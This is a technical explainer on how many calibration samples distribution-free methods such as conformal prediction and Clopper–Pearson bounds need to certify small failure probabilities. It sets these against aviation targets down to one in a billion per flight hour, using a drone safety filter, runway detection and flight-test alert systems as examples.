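# How many calibration samples it takes to certify very small failure probabilities

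## Failure targets and calibration samples

Before an aircraft or a car with a new safety-critical part goes into service, its maker has to convince someone, usually a regulator, that dangerous failures will be rare enough. The requirement is often a failure target, the highest failure probability that a rule or a safety assessment allows per hour, flight, mile or demand. Engineers have decades of practice in arguing that pumps, valves and wiring meet such targets. This is harder to argue for components that learn their behaviour from data, because nobody can tell from a neural network's parameters how often it will badly misjudge a position from a camera image.

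One response is to run the trained model on fresh cases with known answers, measure its errors, and work out a bound that future errors will rarely exceed. Some methods turn these measurements into a distribution-free guarantee, which holds whatever the shape of the error distribution. To support a failure rate of δ, these methods need on the order of 1/δ independent cases. That is manageable for a rate of one in a hundred, but civil aviation works with targets as low as one in a billion, which would require on the order of a billion cases.

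### The targets for large aeroplanes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grade failure conditions by their effects on the aeroplane and the people in it. A failure condition is a state of the aeroplane caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all braking. The American definitions are in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on rule 25.1309. The European counterpart, AMC 25.1309, is in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and the provisions that follow it. The agencies have harmonised their classes and numbers.

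| Class | Typical effect | Term in the rules | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew may no longer cope; a few people seriously or fatally injured | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

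Each target applies to one failure condition and is an average per flight hour. Analysts calculate this average by dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the lives of all aeroplanes of the type by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. If a thousand aeroplanes each fly 60,000 hours, a catastrophic condition with an average probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has about a 6% chance of ever occurring on any of them. This fits the definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the event during the entire operational life of the type. For minor conditions, the target is only a reference value, and applicants need not show by calculation that they meet it.

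### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from dividing up a budget. EASA starts from the historical record, in which operational and airframe-related causes produced about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aeroplane's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. A new design should do no worse, so the budget for all its catastrophic system failures together is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

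A total of that kind is awkward to use, because nobody can check it before analysing every system on the aeroplane numerically and adding up the results. The regulators therefore assumed that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each of them an equal share:

10⁻⁶ (serious accidents per hour) × 1/10 (share due to systems) ÷ 100 (failure conditions) = 10⁻⁹ per hour

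EASA says it chose the figure of a hundred failure conditions "arbitrarily". An aeroplane with a thousand such conditions, each at its limit, would have ten times the allowed total failure probability, even though each condition met its own limit.

According to the FAA, the British authorities devised the budget for Concorde in the 1960s. At first they set only the cumulative cap of 10⁻⁷, with no limit for a single catastrophic condition. During certification they found it onerous and somewhat impractical to add up every hazard, so they divided the cap into a hundred equal shares. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since because, it says, aeroplanes designed under them have proved acceptably safe in service.

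The 10⁻⁹ figure is neither a measured property of aeroplanes nor a sufficient test. The FAA writes that the values are not accident-rate goals. It will normally accept a calculated result within a factor of three of the target, but it will reject a compliant calculation if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Separately, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it appears. *System Design and Analysis*, an older text from the Joint Aviation Authorities, the European body that preceded EASA, gives a reason relevant to sampling: a service record in which a particular failure has never occurred "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

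So analysts generally reach 10⁻⁹ by multiplying larger probabilities. If two independent parts each fail about three times in 100,000 hours, both fail within the same hour about once in a billion hours. Test rigs and service records can support the rate for each part, but no one observes the joint rate directly. It depends on the claim that the parts fail independently.

### Assurance levels

The calculation above covers parts that wear out or break at random, but not mistakes in the design. Engineers can find design mistakes in a simple device by testing it exhaustively. EASA accepts that for a complex device this may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system can be in, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. The accepted substitute is development assurance, which is planned, systematic work on requirements, design, review and verification, intended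 to give adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors.

A component's assurance level determines how much of this work it needs. Electronic Design's *DO-178B* (2003), a short trade-press introduction to the airborne software guideline of the same name, lists five levels: A for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect. The levels run parallel to the numerical targets, but "level A" is not equivalent to 10⁻⁹.

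That reading is wrong, or at least contested. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes failure rates and levels as addressing different concerns, connected only because the severity of a failure determines both. Hardware and software both get a level, but only hardware gets a failure rate.

EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) records industry objections to the agency's proposal to list the required level among the safety objectives, next to the probabilities. Airbus refused to accept a level as a safety objective. Boeing warned that the wording might lead readers to infer a relationship between a component's level and its probability of failure, and the agency agreed. An individual commenter added that a design error can defeat several identical backup systems at once without any part breaking, which is a different kind of event from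 a random failure. EASA withdrew the proposal but still held that, for development errors, "extremely improbable" translates into the confidence that level A provides.

Learned components don't fit this division because they run as software but have a measurable error rate. Pai expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a numerical target for them, which would require evidence that the components meet the target.

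### Conformal prediction

The simplest distribution-free evidence of this kind comes from conformal prediction, which sets an error bound by ranking past errors. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its use in robots and other autonomous systems. For a model that estimates a vehicle's position from a camera image, the usual version of the method goes like this:

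1. Train the model on one set of images, then freeze it.
2. Hold out further images for which the true position is available. These are the calibration samples, and the model must not have learned from them.
3. Score the model on each one. Here the score is the distance between the estimated and the true position.
4. Rank the scores from smallest to largest.
5. Take a high rank as the bound. With n samples and a permitted miss rate δ, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

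The miss rate is the probability that a new case's error exceeds the bound. With 100 samples and a miss rate of 5%, step 5 gives 95.95, which rounds up to 96, so the bound is the 96th smallest error.

The proof is a counting argument. A new image produces a 101st error, and if nothing distinguishes it from the other hundred, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in one of the lowest 96 is 96/101, or just over 95%. This doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model, though a poor model gets a wide bound. With too few samples, the required rank is higher than the number of observed errors, so there is no finite bound.

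The guarantee requires the calibration samples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card changes the odds for the next. Images from summer afternoons followed by one from a foggy January night are not exchangeable, nor, in general, are simulated images followed by a real one. Without exchangeability, the ranking still yields a number, but the guarantee no longer holds.

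The 95% from the counting argument is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it averages over everything random, including which hundred images the engineers happened to collect. Lindemann and colleagues check it on a simulated robot that has to reach two places it can locate only through noisy sensors. They set the miss rate at 5% and repeat the procedure 500 times for each calibration set size, drawing a new calibration set and a new test case every time. The bound held in 96.3% of the runs with 100 samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000, which is as close to 95% as one would expect from 500 trials.

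An engineer certifying a product has only one calibration set, though, and it may happen to contain few difficult images. For continuous errors, the theory gives the exact spread of the true miss rate across possible calibration sets. With 100 samples and the 96th smallest error as the bound, the true miss rate is worse than 5% for about 44% of those sets. With 1,000 samples, the spread around 5% is about a third as wide.

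Choosing a higher rank fixes this. If the engineer takes the 99th smallest of the 100 errors instead of the 96th, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% drops to just under 4%. This is a calibration-conditional guarantee. It combines a miss rate δ on new cases, here 5%, with a confidence of 1 − β, where β is the chance of drawing a calibration set for which the stated bound is false, here just under 4%. A certifier will presumably want this kind of guarantee, since the question is whether this particular bound holds in this particular product.

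### Safety filters and the size of the gap

An error bound matters most when another component relies on it. One example is a safety filter, which overrides any controller command that could lead to an unsafe state. Suppose a vehicle must stay at least ten metres from an obstacle, and its learned position sensor has an error bound of two metres. The filter then keeps the estimated distance above twelve metres. As long as the sensor's true error is within two metres, the true distance is at least ten, whatever the controller commands.

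Lindemann and colleagues build the same margin into the robot's plan. The robot must come within 0.6 units of each place, so they subtract the error bound from 0.6 and have the robot aim to come within that smaller distance of the sensor's estimate of its location. By the triangle inequality, the robot then comes within 0.6 units of the true location whenever the sensor error is within the bound.

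Outside the bound, the reasoning gives no protection. The filter may approve a command that drives the vehicle into the obstacle, and it cannot detect the error. Many misses would do no harm, because the vehicle is usually far from the limit. But unless the designers have a further argument for how often a miss is harmless, they have to count every miss as a failure of the filter and compare the sensor's full miss rate with the failure target in the safety assessment.

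Calibration sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of cases. With 1,000 cases, conformal prediction can give a finite bound only for miss rates of about one in a thousand or higher, and at the lowest such rate the bound is the largest error in the set. Numerically, that rate matches the target for a minor failure condition and is a million times the target for a catastrophic one.

The target is even harder to meet because aviation failure rates are measured per flight hour, while conformal prediction error rates are measured per case. A filter that reads its sensor ten times a second processes 36,000 cases an hour. If each reading could independently cause a disaster, the miss rate per reading would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The real requirement is less extreme because successive images are similar, so errors come in runs. But even if one case could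 represent a whole flight hour, certifying a rate of 10⁻⁹ would take about a billion independent cases, each with a known true position. Collecting them at one per second would take nearly 32 years.

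## A safety filter with a learned position sensor: how many samples a miss rate costs

Suppose a drone inspects a bridge and must stay at least five metres away from it. A neural network estimates the drone's position from camera images. On calibration flights, the engineers also track the drone with an accurate reference system, measure the network's errors, and use them to compute an error radius r. They pass r to a safety filter, which blocks any command that would bring the estimated position within 5 + r metres of the bridge. The filter is conventional software, and the engineers have proved that the drone stays at least five metres from the bridge as long as its true position is within r of the estimate.

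Images from one flight resemble each other, so the engineers treat each hour-long flight as one calibration sample and score it by its largest position error. A miss is a flight on which the error exceeds r at some point, and the miss rate δ is the probability of a miss on the next flight. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, also treat each robot trajectory as one sample, because separate runs can be independent even when successive moments of one run are not.

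### The limit on a verified filter

The probability of a safe flight has two parts:

P(safe) = P(no miss) × P(safe, given no miss) + P(miss) × P(safe, given a miss)

The filter's proof establishes that a flight without a miss is safe with probability 1. It doesn't cover flights with a miss, where the probability of safety could be as low as 0. If the miss rate is at most δ, the drone is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The same premises can't support a stronger guarantee, because they allow for a drone that has a miss on exactly a share δ of its flights and hits the bridge each time. That drone is safe with probability exactly 1 − δ.

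A better filter would hardly lower the bound on unsafe flights. Suppose the engineers had no proof and could show only that the filter fails on at most one flight in 10,000. With a miss rate of 1%, their bound would be 1.01%, and a complete proof would reduce it to 1%.

Published systems have the same limit. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines conformal error bounds with formal verification, and in one of its case studies the bounds held in about 95% of tests. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) treats upward and downward errors separately so that the controller can avoid unnecessary caution. That can improve the robot's performance at a given δ, but δ still limits the safety claim.

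### The fewest flights for a finite radius

The conformal rank, (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up, cannot be higher than the number of calibration flights n:

(n + 1)(1 − δ) ≤ n, which rearranges to n ≥ 1/δ − 1

For a miss rate of 1%, the minimum is 99 flights, and the radius is then the largest of the 99 errors. With 98 flights, the next flight has the largest error of all 99 with probability 1/99, which is slightly more than 1%. (The probability is exactly 1/99 if no two errors are equal, and ties can only lower it, as the version of the inequality in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) makes explicit.) The largest measured error is therefore too small to serve as the radius, so the method returns an infinite radius and the filter never lets the drone take off.

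The requirement of 1/δ − 1 flights is for a marginal guarantee, which averages over calibration sets. To see what a single set provides, let q be the error that a share δ of all flights exceed. A radius smaller than q has a true miss rate above δ. If the radius is the largest of n errors, it is smaller than q only when every calibration flight stayed below q, and for independent flights the probability of that is

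(1 − δ)ⁿ

With 99 flights and a miss rate of 1%, this comes to 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. For smaller δ, the value at the marginal minimum stays near 37%, because (1 − δ)^(1/δ − 1) approaches 1/e. So more than a third of the calibration sets that just meet the marginal requirement give a radius too small. The average miss rate over all sets is still exactly 1%, because the other sets give radii larger than necessary. For about 5% of sets of 99 flights, the true miss rate is above 3%.

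Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in a small experiment in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*. They wanted to warn a robot of an impending failure, and first studied an artificial problem in which the robot fails if the sum of a visible signal and a hidden disturbance exceeds a threshold. They built conformal failure predictors from many different training sets, with a target error of 5%. The average error was below the target, but errors varied enough between predictors that many exceeded 5%. A designer with only one training set cannot tell whether the resulting predictor meets the target.

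More recent work confirms this for one calibration set and many predictions. *False Coverage Proportion Control for Conformal Prediction* describes splitting a dataset repeatedly into calibration and test parts, and finds that standard conformal prediction may miss its target in most of the splits. However, Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction*, gives new proofs that the standard method comes close to its target with high probability over the calibration data.

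These results are compatible, because "near" refers to the share of cases inside the bound. With 99 flights and a 1% target, the true miss rate typically differs from the target by about one percentage point. A small fall in the share of flights inside the radius, from 99% to 98%, doubles the number of misses.

### The price of confidence

To get a calibration-conditional guarantee, the engineers limit the probability of an unlucky calibration set to β. With the largest error as the radius, they need

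(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ β, which gives n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − δ)

For small δ, this is approximately ln(1/β)/δ. At 95% confidence, β = 0.05 and ln(1/β) = ln 20 ≈ 3, so we need about 3/δ samples. This is the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Miss rate δ | Flights for a marginal guarantee | Flights for a calibration-conditional guarantee at 95% confidence | Flying time for the latter |
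|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 9 | 29 | 29 hours |
| 10⁻² | 99 | 299 | 12 days |
| 10⁻³ | 999 | 2,995 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | 29,956 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁵ | about 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁶ | about 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁷ | about 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁸ | about 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁹ | about 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years |

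A hundred drones flying around the clock would need three and a half years to collect enough samples to support a miss rate of one in a million. For one in a billion, they would need about 3,400 years, and the network, the camera and the flying conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra samples than lowering the miss rate. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the requirement from 3/δ to 6.9/δ samples. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which makes an unlucky sample practically impossible, and even that requires only about 37/δ samples. Reducing the miss rate by a factor of ten always takes ten times as many flights.

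The number of flights needed also depends on the formula. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues gives a correction that raises the quantile level from 1 − δ to 1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/2n). It is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For δ = 1% and 95% confidence, this correction requires about 15,000 flights to give a finite radius, fifty times the number in the table. A second correction in the survey, which is better suited to small miss rates, requires about 1,700.

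Farid and colleagues use a different theory, PAC-Bayes, which bounds a predictor's errors even when the same data helped to train it. Its safety margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. At 95% confidence, their formula requires at least about 45,000 samples for a bound of 1%, even if the predictor makes no errors. They tested the method on a drone that dodges obstacles, using 10,000 simulated environments to prepare the predictor and another 10,000 to compute the bound. The bound on wrong predictions was 12.8%. The measured rate in simulation was 10.1%, and there was one wrong prediction in 15 real flights.

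The minimum sample count, ln β / ln(1 − δ), needs no such approximation. Vincent and colleagues give it for robots and trace the underlying result to the statistics literature of 1945. They call this classical bound "seemingly unknown to many practitioners".

### Allowing a few exceedances

Taking the largest error as the radius makes the filter sensitive to a single bad flight. If an insect lands on the lens and the estimate is off by 40 metres, the radius becomes 40 metres, and the drone has to stay 45 metres from the bridge. The engineers may prefer to use the second or third largest error, so that the errors on one or two calibration flights exceed the radius.

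The cost follows from the binomial distribution. If the radius is too small, then at most k of the n flights had errors above q, where k is the number of exceedances allowed. The engineers therefore need

P(at most k exceedances in n flights, each with probability δ) ≤ β

At 95% confidence, this requires about 4.7/δ flights with one exceedance and 6.3/δ with two. For a miss rate of 1%, it takes 299 flights with no exceedances, 473 with one and 628 with two. For a miss rate of one in a billion, the flying time grows from 340,000 years with no exceedances to about 540,000 with one and 720,000 with two.

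Lin and Bansal show the effect of allowing some failures in an example with three simulated vehicles that must not collide. A neural network computes a set of starting positions and headings from which the vehicles should be able to avoid each other, and they test random starting states from that set. When they allowed no failures, they could certify a set with a volume of 0.56 as 99.999% safe. Allowing some failures let them certify a volume of 0.81, but only as 99.974% safe. The second set was about 45% larger, but its permitted failure rate was 26 times as high.

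The engineers have to choose the number of allowed exceedances before they see the errors. Suppose they choose zero, make 299 flights, and then discard the largest error because it looks like an outlier. If they would do this with any calibration set, the chance that the radius is too small rises from 5% to 20%.

The same calculation helps when flights are scarce. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) study fast approximations to computationally intensive engineering simulations. Their example has 100 calibration samples and a permitted miss rate of 10%. They report that with the standard conformal rank, around 46% of calibration sets give a true miss rate above 10%, and around 10% give one above 14%.

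The user specifies the highest acceptable miss rate and a confidence, and the correction finds the lowest rank that achieves both. With 100 samples, a 10% miss rate and 95% confidence, it moves the bound from the 91st smallest error to the 96th. The paper presents this as a new guarantee for conformal predictors, but the binomial condition above gives the same rank with four exceedances. The corrected bound is wider, though the corrected and standard ranks converge for large samples.

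The correction cannot make up for too few flights, though. With 100 flights and a miss rate of 1%, no rank gives 95% confidence, because even the largest observed error is too small a bound in 37% of cases.

Even large datasets often leave few samples for each bound, because engineers often want a separate bound for each region or condition. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues mention predictions for particular parts of an aircraft, some of which appear only rarely in costly data. If the drone's engineers want a 1% miss rate in each of ten lighting conditions, with 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold, each condition gets a tenth of the permitted β. Each condition then needs 528 flights, or 5,280 in total.

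### When the radius is already fixed

So far, the engineers have fixed the miss rate and let the data determine the radius. Sometimes the radius is fixed instead. If the drone has to fly through a gap that leaves room for an error of only two metres, the engineers need to know how often the error exceeds two metres. Each flight is then a hit or a miss, and they estimate the probability of a miss from the number of misses, just as they would estimate the bias of a coin from the number of heads.

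Several research groups have used calibration-conditional conformal prediction for this. Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that these groups' reasoning is invalid. ("Training-conditional" is their term for what this reference calls calibration-conditional.) They criticise the work by Lin and Bansal, the work by Vincent and colleagues, and a 2024 paper by Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal that builds on Lin and Bansal's method.

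In their version of the argument, Lin and Bansal run n trials and count k failures. They set the conformal error rate to (k + 1)/(n + 1), which places the bound at the worst trial that was still safe, and then read the conformal guarantee as a statement about the probability of failure. The mistake is in how they set the error rate. The theorem holds for an error rate chosen in advance, but theirs depends on the calibration data.

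Coppola and Mazo explain the problem with an example of only two calibration samples. For the drone, the engineers decide in advance what they will predict. If at least one of the two calibration flights stays within two metres, they predict that the next flight will too. If both miss, they predict only that the next flight will either stay within two metres or not. For a permitted miss rate of 90%, the theorem gives 81% confidence, meaning that at least 81% of calibration pairs lead to a prediction with at least a 10% chance of coming true.

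Now suppose the true miss rate is 95%. The prediction "within two metres" has only a 5% chance of coming true, which is too low. The empty prediction is always true, and the engineers make it whenever both flights miss, which happens for 90.25% of pairs. The theorem holds, but only because they make it so often. If one flight hits and one misses, they predict "within two metres", and they would be wrong to conclude that the miss rate is at most 90%. The 81% describes the whole rule, including the occasions when the prediction is useless. Coppola and Mazo conclude that the theorem shows how often a prediction set is good enough, and doesn't estimate the miss rate.

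They recommend standard binomial confidence intervals, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval of 1934. Its upper limit is the highest miss rate at which k or fewer misses in n flights would have a probability of at least β. With 299 flights and 95% confidence, the limit is 1.0% for no misses, 1.6% for one and 2.1% for two. The limit rises with the count, so the engineers don't have to choose the permitted number of misses in advance, but they do have to choose the radius without looking at these flights.

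The error does less damage than the word "invalid" suggests, at least for the main formulas. Lin and Bansal's inequality for a failure rate with confidence 1 − β is the same as the Clopper–Pearson formula, and so is the bound on failure probability by Vincent and colleagues, who say so themselves. The numbers these formulas give are therefore right despite the error in the derivation.

The engineers can also derive this limit soundly from ranks. They can commit to 299 flights and accept the two-metre radius only if the largest error is below two metres. If the true miss rate is above 1%, they have a less than 5% chance of wrongly accepting the radius. If they do the equivalent test for every possible miss rate and report the lowest rate that passes, they get exactly the Clopper–Pearson limit.

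The marginal version of the argument is more misleading because it uses (k + 1)/(n + 1) itself as a bound on the failure rate. Suppose the true miss rate is 1% and the engineers make 1,000 flights. About 46% of the time, they will see nine misses or fewer, and (k + 1)/(n + 1) will be below the true rate. The formula gives a reasonable estimate, slightly too high on average, but it doesn't give a bound with useful confidence. For nine misses, the Clopper–Pearson limit is about 1.6%. Lin and Bansal state the marginal version in a remark, and *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) still relied on it nine months after Coppola and Mazo published their correction.

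Vincent and colleagues note that most standard intervals other than Clopper–Pearson, including the textbook one based on the normal distribution, can fall short of their stated confidence. With no misses, the textbook interval gives an upper limit of zero, however few flights there were. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses Clopper–Pearson for this reason. It groups situations into bins, computes an interval for a vision model's detection probability in each, and divides the permitted error among the bins so that all the intervals hold simultaneously with the desired confidence.

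Engineers need to make a similar adjustment when they compare several candidates and keep the best. Vincent and colleagues say earlier work on robots overlooked this step. If the drone's engineers test ten position networks on the same recorded flights, they need 528 flights instead of 299 to certify a 1% miss rate for whichever network they choose. This takes fewer flights than certifying the ten lighting conditions, because every flight can test all ten networks.

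None of this changes the table. With no misses, the Clopper–Pearson limit reduces to the rule of three, so a fixed radius needs at least as many flights as one taken from the data.

### Why other distribution-free methods need as many

Comparing two possible worlds shows that no cleverer method can extract more from the same flights. In the first, the position network makes only small errors. The second is identical except that on each flight, with probability p, low sun in the lens shifts the position estimate by the full width of the flying area.

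In the second world, the probability that none of n calibration flights includes this failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none does, the recorded errors have the same distribution as in the first world, so a method that uses only the errors cannot distinguish the two worlds.

Take a method that always returns a useful radius, meaning one smaller than the flying area. In the second world, every such radius has a miss rate of at least p. Let p be just above δ. Whenever the calibration flights are clean, the method returns a radius whose true miss rate is above δ, so its guarantee is false with a probability of at least (1 − p)ⁿ. A calibration-conditional guarantee allows this to happen with a probability of at most β. As p approaches δ, the condition becomes

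(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ β

This is the same inequality as for the largest error, so the simple rule is optimal. For a miss rate of 1% at 95% confidence, every distribution-free method that always returns a useful radius needs at least 299 flights.

The condition "always" matters because without it, a method could satisfy the guarantee with no flights by returning an infinite radius with probability 1 − β and a radius of zero with probability β. This is an extreme case of the empty predictions in Coppola and Mazo's example. A more reasonable method might refuse to give a radius half the time, even in the first world. By the same argument, it would need (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ 2β, or about 2.3/δ flights at 95% confidence, so refusing half the time reduces the number of flights by less than a quarter.

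The two-world argument gives a weaker lower bound for a marginal guarantee. In the second world, the method misses if the calibration flights are clean and the next flight includes the failure, which happens with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ. This probability must be at most δ for every p. Its maximum, at p = 1/(n + 1), is at least 1/(e(n + 1)), so the method needs at least 1/(eδ) − 1 flights, or about 0.37/δ. For a 1% miss rate, that is 36 flights, compared with the 99 that conformal prediction uses.

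This gap closes when there are many kinds of failure. Suppose there is a long list of equally likely error sizes, each larger than any radius the method would return from data containing only smaller ones. The method then misses whenever the next flight has the largest error of all n + 1 flights. As the list grows, ties become negligible and the probability of a miss approaches 1/(n + 1), so keeping it to δ again requires 1/δ − 1 flights. Conformal prediction therefore also uses no more flights than a marginal guarantee requires.

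Vincent and colleagues use a similar construction to show that some quantities have no distribution-free bound at all. If errors can be arbitrarily large, a rare failure can raise the average error by any amount, so engineers can't bound the average from any number of clean flights unless they already know a maximum error. They can still bound how often the error exceeds a given radius, because that frequency doesn't depend on how large the excess is.

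Calibration errors alone cannot show whether the drone's low-sun failure never happens or happens once in a million flights, unless someone flies on the order of a million times. Otherwise, engineers can rule out the rare failure only by other means, such as showing from the optics that the sun cannot reach the lens, forbidding flights at low sun, or assuming something about the shape of the error distribution. According to Farid and colleagues, statistical methods in general have the same limit, and when a robot already succeeds 99.9% of the time, meaningful guarantees may take a very large number of samples unless engineers make further assumptions.

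## Runway detection and flight-test monitoring: what conformal prediction has certified

Researchers have applied conformal prediction to runway detectors, alerts for pilots and drivers, and safety filters for cars. They mostly allow miss rates between 2% and 30%, and their calibration sets range from about 50 to 10,000 cases.

### Enlarging the box around a runway

An aircraft that lands using a camera must first find the runway in the image. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) studied this step in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, for a landing system of the kind Airbus is researching. A neural network draws a box around the runway, and the system crops the image to that box. Later stages find the runway's corners and calculate the aircraft's position from them. The position becomes unreliable with fewer than three corners in view, so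 the box must contain the whole runway. It must also fit closely, because a loose crop makes the corners harder to locate precisely.

The two networks the researchers tested usually drew boxes that overlapped the runway well but almost never contained all of it. The networks scored 0.8 and 1.3 out of 100 on an accuracy measure that counts a box only if it does both. The researchers therefore enlarged every box. On each calibration image, they measured how far the true runway extended past each of the predicted box's four sides. They ranked these errors separately for each side and moved that side outwards by one of the larger errors. The margin is a fixed number of pixels in one version and a fixed share of the box's width or height in the other. To keep the whole box's failure rate at or below δ, they allowed each side a rate of δ/4, because the chance that at least one side fails is at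 most the sum of the four sides' failure probabilities.

The runway detection study used 1,852 of its 2,315 real and synthetic test images (80%) for calibration and permitted a miss rate of 30%. On the remaining images, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway 74% to 77% of the time, and the accuracy score rose to between 53 and 57. The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side, which made the boxes 11% to 16% larger in linear size. Fixed margins reduced ordinary accuracy more than proportional ones did, probably because a few pixels matter more for a small, distant runway.

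Zouzou and colleagues report results only for the 30% rate, and note that lower rates generally need larger boxes. The number of errors larger than the margin falls quickly with the rate, from 137 of the 1,852 on each side at 30% to 45 at 10% and three at 1%. Below about 0.22%, there are too few errors for the method to give a finite margin.

How much the margin grows depends on the shape of the error distribution. If the errors on each side were normally distributed around zero, going from 30% to 1% would roughly double the margin. If instead the chance of exceeding a given error were inversely proportional to the square of its size, the margin would grow by a factor of 5.5, from about 9 pixels to 48.

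The guarantee also excludes runways that the network fails to find. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of box enlargement to railway signals and states that the guarantee covers only correct detections. A runway detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover.

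With that condition, a miss rate of zero is easy to achieve. The true runway can't extend past any side of the predicted box by more than the box's width or height, so a box with the same center and three times the width and height always contains it. This requires no calibration data, but the larger box has nine times the area and is useless for cropping. Conformal prediction is useful here because it keeps the box small. It doesn't bound how often the network misses the runway altogether, which is arguably the more dangerous failure.

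Using the method in flight raises a further problem. In *Trustworthy AI for Autonomous Vision-Based Landing*, a master's thesis on the same work, Zouzou (2025) considers exchangeability acceptable for separate images but not for the video stream of a landing. For video, Zouzou limits conformal prediction to evaluation.

### Alerts for pilots and drivers

For a warning system, a miss is a dangerous situation without a timely alert, so only dangerous situations count as calibration samples. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* describes such a system, built for test pilots by researchers from Stanford University and the US Air Force. These pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres on aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain and need a clear criterion for when to abort.

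In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot applies rudder one way for a second and then the other way. The aircraft's parameters vary at random, and a run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and checks whether the prediction is closer to past unsafe runs or to safe ones. Conformal prediction sets the alert threshold.

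The researchers built the monitor from 50 unsafe runs, repeated this with ten datasets, and tested on 500 trajectories. The share of unsafe runs in which the monitor gave less than a quarter of a second's warning, or none, stayed below the permitted miss rate. The guarantee applies to a real aircraft only if the aircraft's parameters behave like another draw from the simulated range.

They argue that the method is useful because a pilot can act on it. The monitor shows one number, the lowest permitted miss rate at which it would not give an alert, and the pilot aborts when this number reaches the rate chosen before the flight. A 5% miss rate is useful because it applies only to manoeuvres that are about to become unsafe. If one manoeuvre in 100 would become unsafe, about one in 2,000 would do so without a timely alert.

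Luo, Zhao and colleagues had already developed the same idea for drivers in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2023), which first appeared in 2021. They arrive at the same minimum of about 1/δ − 1 unsafe examples, and with fewer, their method always alerts. They also prove that, with T unsafe examples, any rule that uses only the ranking of its danger scores must raise a false alarm in at least a fraction 1 − (T + 1)δ of safe situations. With 50 examples and a miss rate δ of one in a thousand, that is about 95%.

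Luo and colleagues' system worked well at a miss rate of 5% when they calibrated it with 50 to 70 unsafe examples from recordings of real traffic. Misses stayed within the theoretical bound, and on one of the two datasets well under 1% of safe situations triggered an alarm. They also tested the method on a robot that picks up objects, where a 5% miss rate came with 11% false alarms. The guarantee can hold even when the system is useless. When they replaced the robot's danger score with random numbers, the miss rate still met the guarantee, but false alarms rose to between 90% and 95%.

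Luo and colleagues argue that a marginal guarantee suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision and so has little reason to care whether failures are correlated. They concede that it is less reassuring for the operator of a large fleet, because many warnings could fail together. To check for this, they reshuffled one driving dataset 100 times and found what they call a very low variance in the miss rate.

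For a 2% target, however, their variance of 0.00096 corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points, which is larger than the target. Independent failures would produce roughly the same variance with about 50 unsafe examples each for calibration and testing. So the data show no sign of correlated failures, but they also show that one small calibration set gives little information about a 2% miss rate.

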